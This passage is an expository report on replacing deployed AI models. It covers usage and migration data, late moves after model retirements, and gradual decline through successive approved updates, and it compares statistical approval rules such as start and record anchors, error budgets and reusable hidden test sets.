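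Only 114 of the 528 candidates passed. The rule reduced the models' average prediction error by 0.04% compared with keeping the incumbent and updating it continuously, and by 0.08% compared with installing every candidate after the same one-week wait. Automatic replacement was therefore slightly worse than never replacing the incumbent. The gains are tiny, and forecasts of this kind can be checked within five minutes. A model that gives medical or career advice would need a much longer trial. Feng proposes a rule that adjusts how readily it approves updates as monitoring data accumulate, but has tested it only in simulations and on existing datasets.

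Equal burdens are hardest to define for rare failures. A candidate that has not yet entered service cannot match the incumbent's long clean record, but the incumbent had no such record when it was approved either. A fairer standard would hold the candidate to the requirements the incumbent would face if it were applying for the first time today. The regulator would then use the incumbent's record since approval to decide how closely to watch the candidate after release.

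## Usage and migration data on how long older models stay in service

If accumulated trust regularly kept better models out of service, customers would keep using old models long after better ones appeared. Usage records show some of this, but much of the demand moves to a new model within weeks. Most of these records come from developers and companies that reach models through an *API*, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The records show which model a customer used, but seldom why.

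### How fast demand moves to new models

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers send requests to hundreds of models through one interface. Switching models takes little work there, so the effort should deter developers less than it does elsewhere.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found rapid turnover among models on OpenRouter. The ten most-used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage that month. The same ten accounted for about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Fradkin's earlier *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that use of a new model grows rapidly and then levels off within weeks.

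Many customers moved to new models without waiting for them to build up a track record. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which probably has more large, established customers, the share of firms using the two most popular models fell steeply as soon as GPT-4o arrived in May 2024.

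Market shares exaggerate this switching, however, because total demand was growing quickly. Suppose an old model handles all of a market's 100 requests a day. If demand triples and every additional request goes to a new model, the old model's share falls to a third even though nobody has stopped using it. Something similar happened when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. It gained a large share within a week, partly because it was free in a popular coding app, while use of the other leading models followed its earlier trend.

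The speed of adoption also depends on the work. In programming, Claude 3.7, 4 and 4.5 each took first place from the previous version immediately after release. In trivia and marketing, customers had not moved to the latest version of their favourite model by the end of 2025. They may have had less to gain, since older models already answer trivia questions well.

On Azure, more than half of firms used only one model in any given month. Most of those that used several in June 2025 still gave over 90% of their work to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. A company with a loss allowance would behave in much the same way, although the data don't show how these firms decided what to try. (Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.)

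### Users who stay with an older model

On OpenRouter, where swapping models is easy, demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained substantial after Claude 4 Sonnet appeared. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* says its economists were surprised by this and suggests three explanations: experimenting may cost more than it seems, users may have built their applications around one model, or the models may suit different purposes. Only the first is about users lacking evidence on the newer model. The second is a switching cost, and if the third is correct, the older model may be the right choice.

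*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) tracked OpenRouter users in groups based on the month they began using a model. The study draws on records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Two of its five authors work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and three at OpenRouter.

Most groups of users left quickly, except for early users of certain models. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. Many of GPT-4o mini's launch-month users also stayed, but every later group left quickly. No group stayed with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick.

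Aubakirova and colleagues argue that a model keeps the users whose problem it was the first to solve, because they build their systems around it and have less reason to switch as it becomes cheaper and more reliable. This would be lock-in if a later model did the job better. The researchers could not check whether one did, because they saw only records such as times, model names and amounts of text, not the requests or answers.

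The 40% figure is also weaker evidence of long-term loyalty than it seems. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, so by their fifth month, the May users had been able to switch to a direct successor for a few weeks at most. The study also counts users as retained if they return to the model at all that month, even if they have moved most of their work elsewhere.

Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back after a month or more. Aubakirova and colleagues infer that these users had tried alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work. If so, they chose the older model after comparing it with others and were not locked in.

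Trust may be easier to see in prices. Demirer and colleagues found that models with downloadable weights cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark results, yet handled a minority of the work. Either benchmarks miss real differences in quality, or customers value these models less because of their makers' weaker reputation, privacy worries or limited support. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that customers want to avoid migration costs, but notes that a large enough price difference can outweigh them. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. However, customers' willingness to pay more for closed models protects a type of model or a maker more than any one version, since they can pay more and still upgrade at every release.

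### Older versions that no provider retires

No single provider can retire a model whose weights are public, so these models show what users do when nobody forces them to switch. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests to such models in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a service run by their own company. DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models together received 32% of the requests in the published sample, compared with about 25% for the newer V3.2. Qwen2.5-72B also remained in use after Alibaba released later Qwen models.

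Li, He and colleagues suggest that once a model version has passed a company's own tests and the company has tuned its instructions to it, that version can remain a stable choice after stronger ones appear. They caution that their data can't establish this. Data from a single quarter can't distinguish customers who refused to move from those who were still moving or had recently chosen the older version because it suited them.

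Ollama is a program for running downloadable models on one's own machine. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for publicly accessible Ollama servers for a year from February 2025. Half of the server addresses appeared on five days or fewer, but a few common models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, were found on at least one server on 360 of the 362 days with data. The researchers describe a "deploy-and-leave" pattern, in which operators install a familiar model and change little afterwards.

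The same scans show more clearly that operators neglect to update the Ollama software. Among servers whose version predated the fix for one of five known security flaws, between 0.4% and 2.9% upgraded at the same address by the end of the study. Hardly anyone would keep a version with a known security flaw because they trusted it. These figures don't directly measure how often operators change models, and people who leave a server open to the internet are probably less careful than most. The scans also record which models a server offers, not which ones people use. Xu, Li and colleagues warn against applying their results to other programs for running models.

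### What projects do when a model shuts down

Trust is easier to tell apart from neglect after a model is shut down than during ordinary use, because trust can't explain why a project still calls a model that is no longer available.

Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, with a margin of 79% to 84%. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Kim matched 5,139 code changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to official retirements. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged only 62% to be genuine moves away from a retired model, so Kim adjusted the estimates for false matches. The table shows some of the individual retirements.

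| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Moves made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Projects given longer notice were less likely to move late, but much of the difference comes from the Assistants API. Leaving that service meant rewriting code, which may have made projects plan ahead. Kim's data also end about a month after the service shut down, and overall only 27% of late moves came within a month of a shutdown. If the Assistants API follows the same pattern, its late share will eventually reach almost 40%. That would still be far below the figures for Anthropic's short notices, but about six months' notice did little to prevent late moves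 from the GPT-4 vision preview.

Several details point to neglect. In 94% of moves, developers had to edit the program's source code because they had written the model's name directly into it. The old model then stays in use until someone changes the name, even if nobody has compared it with a new one. Some developers specify a dated version on purpose to keep results reproducible, but the checkers found that this caused trouble in only 6 of 118 genuine moves.

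Projects that had already been through a retirement were no more likely to move on time, either. Among the 85 projects that went through two or more, 73% of moves were late at the first retirement and 73% were late at subsequent ones, although the fixes at subsequent retirements came sooner after the shutdown. With a sample this small, a difference of up to 13 percentage points could have gone undetected.

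The work of switching doesn't explain the delay well. Projects that only send prompts to a model were late about as often as those with far more code to change. Software that makes models easy to swap made the fix smaller, but 70% of the projects that had it still moved after the shutdown. Few projects seem to have compared models before moving. Only 4.5% of the descriptions of these changes mention a set of tests. A developer who had kept the old model for its proven quality would presumably want to run such tests on its replacement.

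The late share overstates how many projects broke. Of the genuine late moves the checkers examined, 40% were repairs to a failing product and 45% were planned changes with no failure mentioned. Public code on GitHub is also a poor guide to companies with formal reviews like Verint's. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of enterprise teams had upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier within the past year, and 11% had changed supplier. If those groups don't overlap, 23% had done neither.

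### When experience makes staying cheaper

A company can also stay with an old model because it has learned to use it well. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using a two-period economic model. In the first period, a company builds a product on the incumbent AI model. In the second, a rival becomes available, and the company compares the cost of adapting each to its product.

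Adapting either model costs more the higher the quality, Q, that the company wants. With equal second-period terms left out, the two costs are

staying: cQ² / (1 + kU)

switching: cQ² / (1 + s)

Here c scales the cost, U is how much people used the product in the first period, and k measures how much the company learns from each unit of use. The incumbent's provider may also have published information and tools that help with the rival, and s measures how much. If both providers charge the same fee, the company stays when kU is at least s.

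If first-period use reduces the cost of staying by a third (kU = 0.5) and published tools reduce the cost of switching by 23% (s = 0.3), the company stays. Xu, Wang and colleagues assume that the two models are about equally capable, but their profit formula can also be used to calculate how much better a rival would have to be. In this example, the rival would have to earn the company about 7% more per unit of use, after fees. If the company had used the incumbent four times as much, that figure would be about 52%.

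The company in this model has no doubts about either option, so a completely reliable report on the rival would change nothing. The obstacle is the switching cost. But the company considers only its profit in the current period. A company that planned further ahead would also count the experience it would gain with the rival, and might switch sooner.

Providers can influence this kind of dependence. When learning is strong enough, the incumbent's provider charges a low fee at first, because customers who use the model more are harder for a rival to win. It may also publish less to make switching harder. A rule that forces it to publish everything can backfire, because the provider may give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee, and the customer then invests less in its product. The danger shrinks or even disappears if the customer's experience carries over to the rival.

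Some experience with an older model carries over to a new one, such as a good set of test questions. Instructions written for the older model may not carry over, and Casey and colleagues point out that a company should ideally adapt them before judging the new one.

### Data that would separate trust, cost and neglect

Total usage can't show which of these explanations is right, because old models would stay in service under all of them. The explanations differ in which customers would move late and what would make them move sooner.

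| Reason for staying | Who would move late | What would speed up the move |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence about the new model | Customers with few graded tasks or slow feedback | Reliable results on the customer's own tasks |
| Switching cost | Customers with much code or many instructions to adapt | Help with the adaptation |
| Neglect | Customers of any kind, until something fails | A reminder or an automatic switch |

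Li, He and colleagues say it would help to have records of usage aligned to release dates, the paths that groups of customers take from version to version, and how long each version stays in use. A researcher would also need to know whether each customer tested the new model before deciding, and what the results were. Without that information, the researcher couldn't distinguish customers who stayed because the old model was better from those who never checked.

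A provider could get clearer answers from an experiment that randomly divides customers who still use an old model into four groups. It would give the first group test results for the new model on their own tasks, help the second adapt to the new model, send the third a reminder, and leave the fourth alone. If 20% of customers normally switch within three months, groups of about 290 each would give the provider an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. The effects might overlap, since a test report also works as a reminder, but comparing the report group with the reminder group would show how much the test results add.

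Xu, Wang and colleagues propose a way to measure the effect of experience with an incumbent model. Researchers would give teams different amounts of practice with it, then set them new tasks with the same quality target. If practice reduces the effort teams need with the incumbent but not with a rival, the experience doesn't transfer.

### Forced retirement and what it breaks

Retiring a model makes the company using it choose again, just as an expiring approval would. This happens whether the company had kept the model out of caution, lack of time or inattention.

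When a model was retired, most of the projects in Kim's study stayed with their provider and typically took the successor it recommended, while 16% added a second provider. Projects whose product had broken were no more likely to change provider than the rest. Retirement therefore moves most customers to whatever the provider offers next, which may not be a good choice, since some updates make particular tasks reliably worse.

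An outage can lose far more successful requests than a better model adds. In the customer-service example, the candidate adds two successes per hundred requests, while an outage loses 95. Each day of outage therefore takes about 47 days of better service to recover. A week-long outage would take 11 months, and by then the new model might itself be close to retirement. A busy company would notice an outage within minutes, so long outages are mostly a danger for products that nobody monitors.

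Some failures are hard to notice even then. In 8% of the genuine moves, the program had hidden the error by returning an empty result, an apology or a made-up answer. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Changing the model name does not always restore service, because some replacements reject settings that the old model accepted. Developers who had fine-tuned a retired model also lost that work and had to fine-tune a new one.

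Much of the evidence about a model also stops being useful when the model is retired. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) raises this problem for fairness audits, which check whether a model treats people differently because of, for example, their names. Companies remain accountable for the decisions their models support, but providers decide when and how to replace those models. A company that audits its model every two years may spend much of that time using a replacement that nobody has audited.

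Providers would lose little by giving longer notice, since few customers leave when a model retires, but many projects don't use the extra time. Kim found that several developers learned of a retirement only from an error message, and suggests putting warnings in the API's replies, where the running program can log them. Developers could also automatically check the model names in their code against providers' retirement lists, and block the release of any program that uses a model about to be retired.

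Retirement dates also need to be credible. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026. From February to July, 23 to 29 projects a week stopped using it, with no increase in departures before the deadline or in repairs after it. When Anthropic shut down three models after about 60 days' notice, projects made 25 times as many fixes as usual in the following week. Kim can't tell whether the difference arose because Google phased out its model gradually or because fewer of the projects depended on it.

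A provider may have to retire a model with a known serious flaw at short notice. For other models, it could reduce the risk of forcing users to switch by keeping the old model ready to restore for a while after shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, so it could bring one back if the successor failed at an important task, but customers can't restore a model without Anthropic's agreement.

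## Decline through a series of approved updates, and the cost of preventing it

Models are released and retired so often that an organisation may replace its own several times in a few years. The service can get steadily worse over these replacements, even though each new version passes a test against the one before it. This *gradual decline*, which medical statisticians call bio-creep, is the opposite problem to lock-in.

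Non-inferiority tests, such as the one Fibresolve's second version passed, allow a model to get worse through a series of approved updates. Suppose the company in the customer-service example accepts an update if it can show, with 95% confidence, that the new version is less than two percentage points worse than the current one. Suppose each update is in fact one point worse, because only the old version succeeds on 3% of tasks and only the new one succeeds on 2%. If both versions are tested on the same set of about 4,300 tasks, such an update passes nine times out of ten. After five approved updates, the success rate has fallen from 95% to 90%, so twice as many requests fail. At the recent pace of releases, five updates take less than a year.

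The decline happens because each approved version becomes the reference for the next. More testing wouldn't prevent it. All five approvals were correct, since every version was within two points of its predecessor, and testing on more tasks would make each one even more likely to pass. If the company instead compared every update with the original model, a version two points below the original would pass only one time in twenty, and a version three points below would almost never pass. The reference model, or its recorded score, is called the *anchor*.

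The company could also require proof that each update is an improvement. But it may have good reasons to accept a model that is only as good as the old one, for example if the new one is cheaper or the old one will soon be retired.

### Six approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) brought this problem from drug trials to machine learning in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They simulated diagnostic software whose maker may propose any change, including a harmful one. An update counts as acceptable if its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) are both no more than five points below the reference, and at least one is higher than the reference.

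They compared six policies. Two involve no testing, with one never updating and the other approving everything. Two test each proposal against a single version, either the latest approved one or the original. The last two require a proposal to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and also limit errors over time. One of these keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 periods below 0.2. The other relaxes that limit whenever a new version proves to be a real improvement.

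In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Every pair of updates therefore made the software worse on both. The policy of testing against the latest version approved about nine updates over 200 periods, and sensitivity fell from 79% to 72%. Approving everything eventually produced a classifier no better than guessing. The other three testing policies lost only about one point.

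The table shows average sensitivity over the whole run for this simulation and three others, each repeated 50 times.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals rise and fall | Same method, growing data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | fell to guessing | 76.2% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Test against latest version | 76.1% | 79.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
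| Test against original | 78.1% | 76.6% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Test against all, fixed error limit | 78.4% | 78.7% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| Test against all, limit relaxed after improvements | 78.4% | 78.7% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

Never updating was the best policy in the simulation where every proposal was slightly worse, but the worst in the other three, by at least six points. Testing against the original failed when proposals first improved and then fluctuated, because the original was by then so far below the current version that a proposal could be much worse than the current version and still pass. That policy approved about 42 updates and ended five points below the stricter ones.

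In both simulations where proposals improved, the error limits slowed progress. Every policy that allowed updates ended at nearly the same level, but the two strictest took longer to get there. (The paper's text mentions a four-point gap between two policies' final models in the last simulation, but its results give 80.2% for both.) The delay still matters to patients examined with the weaker version in the meantime.

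The error limits also depend on the assumption that a model which is better today will be better tomorrow. Feng and colleagues tested a case in which the candidate and incumbent took turns performing better, although the candidate was always worse on average. The policy with the fixed error limit ended at a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was only about two percentage points. The researchers suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

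Outside simulations, an original model left in place can also get worse. Feng later trained models on old records and left them unchanged for about ten years of newer data. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, the average loss, a measure of error, rose from 0.08 to 0.10. For a model that predicts star ratings from Yelp reviews, the error rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15. No fixed approval policy was best in all of Feng's simulations. Feng's adjustable rule did about as well as the best fixed policy or better, but it must be able to withhold an answer in some cases, which someone else then has to handle.

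### When the average rises and one task gets worse

An update can raise the average score and still make some answers worse, as GPT-5.5 did in Xu and Wu's tests. The losses may all fall on one kind of task, such as refunds. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which updates that passed a test of average score failed between 2.5% and 43% of the items the current version had solved.

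Their framework describes a rule for accepting updates by four settings. The *tolerance*, η, is how far the score on any category of task may fall below its anchor. The anchor is the level with which the rule compares each category. The *margin*, τ, is how much the average must improve on the incumbent. The last setting is the evaluation data, which can be fresh and hidden or a fixed set that the designer of the updates can see. The rule accepts a candidate if

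candidate's average − incumbent's average ≥ τ

and, in every category,

candidate's score ≥ anchor − η

Hamm and Zhang study three anchors. The incumbent anchor is the current version's score, the start anchor is the first version's score, and the record anchor is the best score any deployed version has achieved.

One worked example has two categories, which could be refunds and deliveries. The first version handles 50% of refunds and 10% of deliveries correctly. Six updates raise the figure for refunds to 80%. The designer then proposes up to 25 more updates. Each lowers refunds by 1.9 points, which is within the tolerance of 2, and raises deliveries by 3.5. The average therefore rises by 0.8 points with each update, which is more than the margin of 0.5.

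| Anchor | Accepted of the last 25 | Refunds at the end | Deliveries at the end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 25 | 32.5% | 97.5% | 65.0% |
| Start | 16 | 49.6% | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Record | 1 | 78.1% | 13.5% | 45.8% |

The incumbent anchor lets performance on refund requests collapse, and it also produces the version with the highest average, 65%. That version serves customers best if both kinds of request are equally common and important. But if one category is a safety check, such as refusing harmful requests, gains in the other can't make up for losing it.

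With the incumbent anchor, each accepted update can lower a category by up to η, so k updates can lower it by kη. Only the margin limits k, because each update must raise the average by at least that much and the average can't exceed 100%. If the average starts at 30% and the margin is half a percentage point, the limit is 140 updates, which is too many to offer any protection.

With the start anchor, no category falls more than η + 2ε below its starting level, where η is the tolerance and ε is the largest measurement error. The error counts twice because the company measures both the anchor and the candidate. Suppose the first version's true score is 80% but it tests at 75%, and a candidate's true score is 68% but it tests at 73%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the candidate just passes, and the true loss is 12 points, which is the largest possible with errors of up to 5 points, however many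 updates follow. The record anchor gives the same guarantee relative to the best level reached.

### Experiments with a language model

Hamm and Zhang tested the rules on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for six kinds of task, including sums, products and simple geometry. Each run had 50 decisions. Of the two rules without an anchor, one kept any rewrite that scored higher on a fixed test set, and the other required a margin of two standard errors on fresh items. (A standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance.) The three anchored rules also used fresh items and the same margin, with a tolerance of five points.

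Without an anchor, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 13 of 30 runs. With the start or record anchor, this happened in none of 30 runs. In one run, the first accepted rewrite raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%.

In every run, later rewrites repaired the loss enough that it no longer showed in the final version. A company that tested only that version would have missed all 13 cases, but customers of a live service would have dealt with the faulty versions in between.

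Both anchors reduced the average gain. The rule that kept any higher-scoring version gained 44 points on average, while the start anchor gained about 6 points less and the record anchor 10 less. Hamm and Zhang chose tasks that conflict strongly. In a sample of 100 proposed rewrites, 66 raised the average while lowering at least one category by more than five points. The 13 in 30 figure therefore does not estimate how often ordinary model updates ruin a task.

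The incumbent anchor also had no losses in 15 runs, but each run accepted only about four rewrites, too few for small losses to add up. In longer simulations with known true scores, on one problem with strong conflict, the incumbent anchor had lost a category in 15% of runs after 100 decisions, 40% after 200 and 58% after 300. The start and record anchors stayed at or below 1%.

A company could keep the incumbent anchor and allow no loss at any step. In the simulations, this rule protected the categories almost perfectly but blocked many useful updates. In one problem with milder conflict, it gained 8 points, while the start anchor, which compares updates with an older version, gained 46 with a five-point tolerance and protected the categories about equally well.

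With the start anchor, a category can lose what it gained after the start. In one simulated problem, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its best earlier level in 66% of runs with the start anchor, and in at most 2% with the record anchor. The record anchor most resembles accumulated trust, because every good result sets a level that all later candidates must not fall below. A lucky test result could also raise that level, so Hamm and Zhang set the anchors one standard error below the measured scores in these simulations.

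### Keeping an anchor after its model has gone

The start and record anchors are stored scores, so a company can keep using them after the provider retires the models they came from. Feng and colleagues' strictest policies, however, require running every previously approved version on new cases, which is impossible once a hosted model has shut down.

Stored scores are a fair standard only while the tasks stay equally hard. Suppose customers begin to ask harder questions, on which the original model would succeed 90% of the time instead of 95%. A candidate that succeeds on 92% is better than the original, but it fails a check that requires 93%, two points below the original's stored score. If the incumbent now succeeds on only 89%, the check meant to prevent decline keeps the worse model in service, because nobody applies it to the incumbent.

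As with the exploration budget, the company can detect such a change by continuing to grade the incumbent. If the incumbent now clearly fails a check it once passed, the requests have probably changed, and the company needs a new anchor.

### What near-certainty costs

The guarantees hold only if the margin is larger than the measurement error. Hamm and Zhang calculate the largest plausible error in the average gain as

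ν = √(2 · ln(2/δ) / (K · n))

where K is the number of categories, n is the number of test items in each, and δ is the accepted risk of error at each decision. They simulated runs of 300 decisions and set δ at 0.05/300, so that the guarantees hold for a whole run with at least 90% probability. With six categories and 100 items in each, ν is about 0.177. They set the margin 8% higher, at 0.19, so a candidate has to look 19 percentage points better than the incumbent.

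Almost no single edit is that good. The rules accepted one of the 5.4 million proposals made across 18,000 simulated runs. The next table shows how this changes with more test items. Its last two columns give the share of the attainable gain that the start anchor achieved. The attainable gain is what the same rule would have achieved if every score were known exactly.

| Test items per category | Required gain in the average | Edits accepted in 18,000 runs | Attainable gain achieved, milder conflict | Attainable gain achieved, strong conflict |
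|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,200 | 0.055 | 30,357 | 42% | 14% |
| 20,000 | 0.014 | 226,370 | 86% | 77% |

This experiment measures freezing more directly than any other discussed here. Useful edits existed, since with exact scores the average would have risen by roughly 50 points in the milder setting. At every test size, the rule accepted no edit that lowered the true average. But at 100 items it did this by accepting almost no edits, and at 20,000 items each decision takes 240,000 graded answers.

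This freeze happens because the rule requires near-certainty from a small test. The incumbent's age plays no part, since both versions answer the same number of test items. With a margin of two standard errors and the same 100 items, the start anchor achieved about three-quarters of the attainable gain in the milder setting. Across all the rules, about 6% of the edits accepted with that margin brought no real gain. Most companies would probably accept that trade-off for ordinary quality.

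Much of the burden again comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which made the certified margin 10 to 20 standard errors wide. For the two-point lead in the customer-service example, the same method would require about 55,000 shared tasks, or three years of grading at 50 a day. Hamm and Zhang note that a normal approximation reaches the same level of risk with about four standard errors, which would take about 1,600 tasks in that example. In their simulations with 1,200 items, all of the more than 44,000 edits accepted under half the certified margin were real gains. The simulations covered only three artificial problems, so this result does not guarantee that the smaller margin would work as well elsewhere.

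Some margin is still worth having. In another experiment, the language model started from instructions that were already good, so few real improvements remained. Without a margin, the average fell noticeably at some point in 7 of 10 runs, and 54 of the 120 accepted rewrites brought no gain. A margin of one standard error prevented the falls without measurably reducing the gain. With two standard errors, the gain dropped from 3.7 points to 1.3, and no rewrite was accepted in two of the ten runs.

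None of these rules protects anything that the categories don't measure. If an update removes one of several safeguards against the same failure, no score changes, so the rules allow the update.

### An error budget for the whole series

A company that accepts a 5% risk of error in each test will probably approve a useless update if it tests enough of them. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability of ever doing so. Its method sets a total risk, such as 5%, and gives test number k a share of 5% / (k(k + 1)). The first test gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the fortieth 0.003%.

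Each test therefore makes the next one harder to pass. Wu and colleagues calculated how often a real but modest improvement would pass with at most 512 observations. It passes an ordinary test at the 5% level 29% of the time. Under the shared budget, it passes 4.6% of the time at the tenth test and 1% at the fortieth. Even the best possible test could accept it only about 15% of the time at the tenth.

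In simulated series of 40 rounds with modest improvements, the shared budget accepted an average of 0.32 useful updates per series, compared with 1.30 for a separate 5% test each time. It also reduced the share of series with any useless or harmful update from 3.95% to 0.15%. The shared budget thus lost about three-quarters of the useful updates that separate tests accepted, and nearly all of the errors it prevented were updates that made no difference. With larger improvements, it lost only about 6% of the useful updates.

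The researchers also prove that if the evidence from each test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of accepted updates over an endless series is finite. The number of past tests eventually causes the system to stop accepting updates permanently, however good the remaining candidates are.

A company can avoid it by making later tests larger. In the customer-service example, the two-point lead would need about 380 shared tasks at the first test, 1,100 at the tenth and 1,600 at the fortieth. With one candidate every two months, the fortieth test comes after more than six years. The budget is therefore practical for an organisation that chooses among providers' releases, but much harder to sustain for software that proposes changes to itself all day.

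### Reusing one hidden test set

New graded tasks for every update are expensive, and reusing old ones can give misleading results. Hamm and Zhang chose among many rewrites using only 10 test items per category. The test overstated the final gain by 6.8 points when the model that wrote the rewrites could see the items, and by 4.6 points when it couldn't. With 40 items, the overstatement was about one point.

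*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that keeps one test set hidden and reports only whether it accepted each update. The designer of the next update can then learn about the test only from past decisions. REUSE divides the permitted risk among all possible sequences of decisions.

In their experiment, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used the same 2,000 test examples throughout. The table gives results from 30 runs for four of the eight rules they compared.

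| Rule | Updates accepted per run | Accepted updates without a real gain, all runs | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Separate 5% test each time | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Total risk split equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Splitting the risk equally made every test so strict that the program hardly changed. REUSE was just as free of errors and lost almost no final accuracy, probably because it gives a larger share of the risk to the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. With 10,000 test examples, the equal split did almost as well as REUSE.

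The simplest rule ended with the same accuracy as REUSE despite 75 useless or harmful updates. Those mistakes would mainly affect people who used the program while the worse versions were in place.

To provide its guarantee, REUSE withholds the details of failed test items, even though those details could help a designer fix the failures. The guarantee covers only average performance, so performance in one category could still decline. It also assumes that future tasks resemble the test set.

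### A fixed limit in place of a comparison

A company can avoid moving references by checking each version against an absolute standard. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, do this for AI systems that analyse data and decide, for example, whether a new feature in a shopping app increases sales. They want to limit false positives, in which the system reports an effect that doesn't exist.

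A single change of model can make false positives far more common. In one test, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised an analysis system's false-positive rate from 8% to 78%, against a target of 10%.

Sun and colleagues' method, continual validation, tests each proposed version on newly simulated data with no real effect. It deploys the version only if the highest plausible false-positive rate is below about 4.5% in every simulated scenario. The probability of ever deploying a version above that limit is at most 0.5%, however many updates follow. They tried the method on two systems that a language model kept revising, one for drug studies and one for product experiments. Without validation, false-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With validation, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the systems' ability to detect real effects was 82% and 96% of what the best choice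 of valid updates would have given.

A fixed limit gives the incumbent no advantage from its record, because a candidate only has to stay within the limit rather than outperform the incumbent. Later updates face stricter tests here too, but the number of simulated datasets they need grows slowly, and simulated data are easy to produce. The method requires realistic cases with known answers, which are much easier to generate for a statistical test than for a customer's complaint. It also limits only false positives, so successive versions could all stay within the limit while getting worse at finding real effects.

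## Ways to test a successor while limiting harm

A company can learn a lot about a candidate model before any customer depends on it, first by grading its answers offline and then by running it alongside the current model without showing customers its output. It can then give the candidate a small share of real work. The later tests reveal problems that the earlier ones miss, but they expose more people to a model that may be worse. All of these tests take time, during which most customers keep getting the older model.

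### Grading both models on the same requests

A company that extracts totals from invoices can run both models on every invoice and check both answers. Theorists call this *full information*. The company can learn about the candidate without relying on its answers, so it can leave the incumbent in charge until the candidate scores better. In the work that Wu and colleagues cite, protecting the default in this setting sacrifices almost no performance, however long the service runs.

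Full information is available when the right answer doesn't depend on which model is in use, as with demand forecasts or code that must pass a set of tests. It is unavailable when the result depends on how a person reacts, or when the model's decision determines whether anyone sees the result. A lender never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Customer service falls in between, because a grader can check whether a stated delivery date is correct but not whether the customer will come back.

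Both models should answer the same requests. If A and B are their scores on a request, the variance of the difference (how much it varies by chance) is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

The last term is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same requests. In the customer-service example, where the candidate alone succeeds on 3% of requests and the incumbent alone on 1%, it cuts the variance from 0.0766 to 0.0396. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that this extra precision requires no extra data. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), using different items for each system more than doubled the variance on one set of English-to-German translations.

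*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises evaluators to calculate in advance how large a difference their test can detect. The 270 shared tasks mentioned earlier give the 97% model only an even chance of establishing its lead. For a 90% chance at the usual confidence level, the company needs

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.0396 / 0.02² ≈ 850 shared requests

or about 1,640 per model if each gets separate requests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests dividing the size of a test by the size it would need. A test with 200 requests has less than a quarter of what this lead requires. If it finds no clear difference, the company has learned that the test was too small, not that the models are equal.

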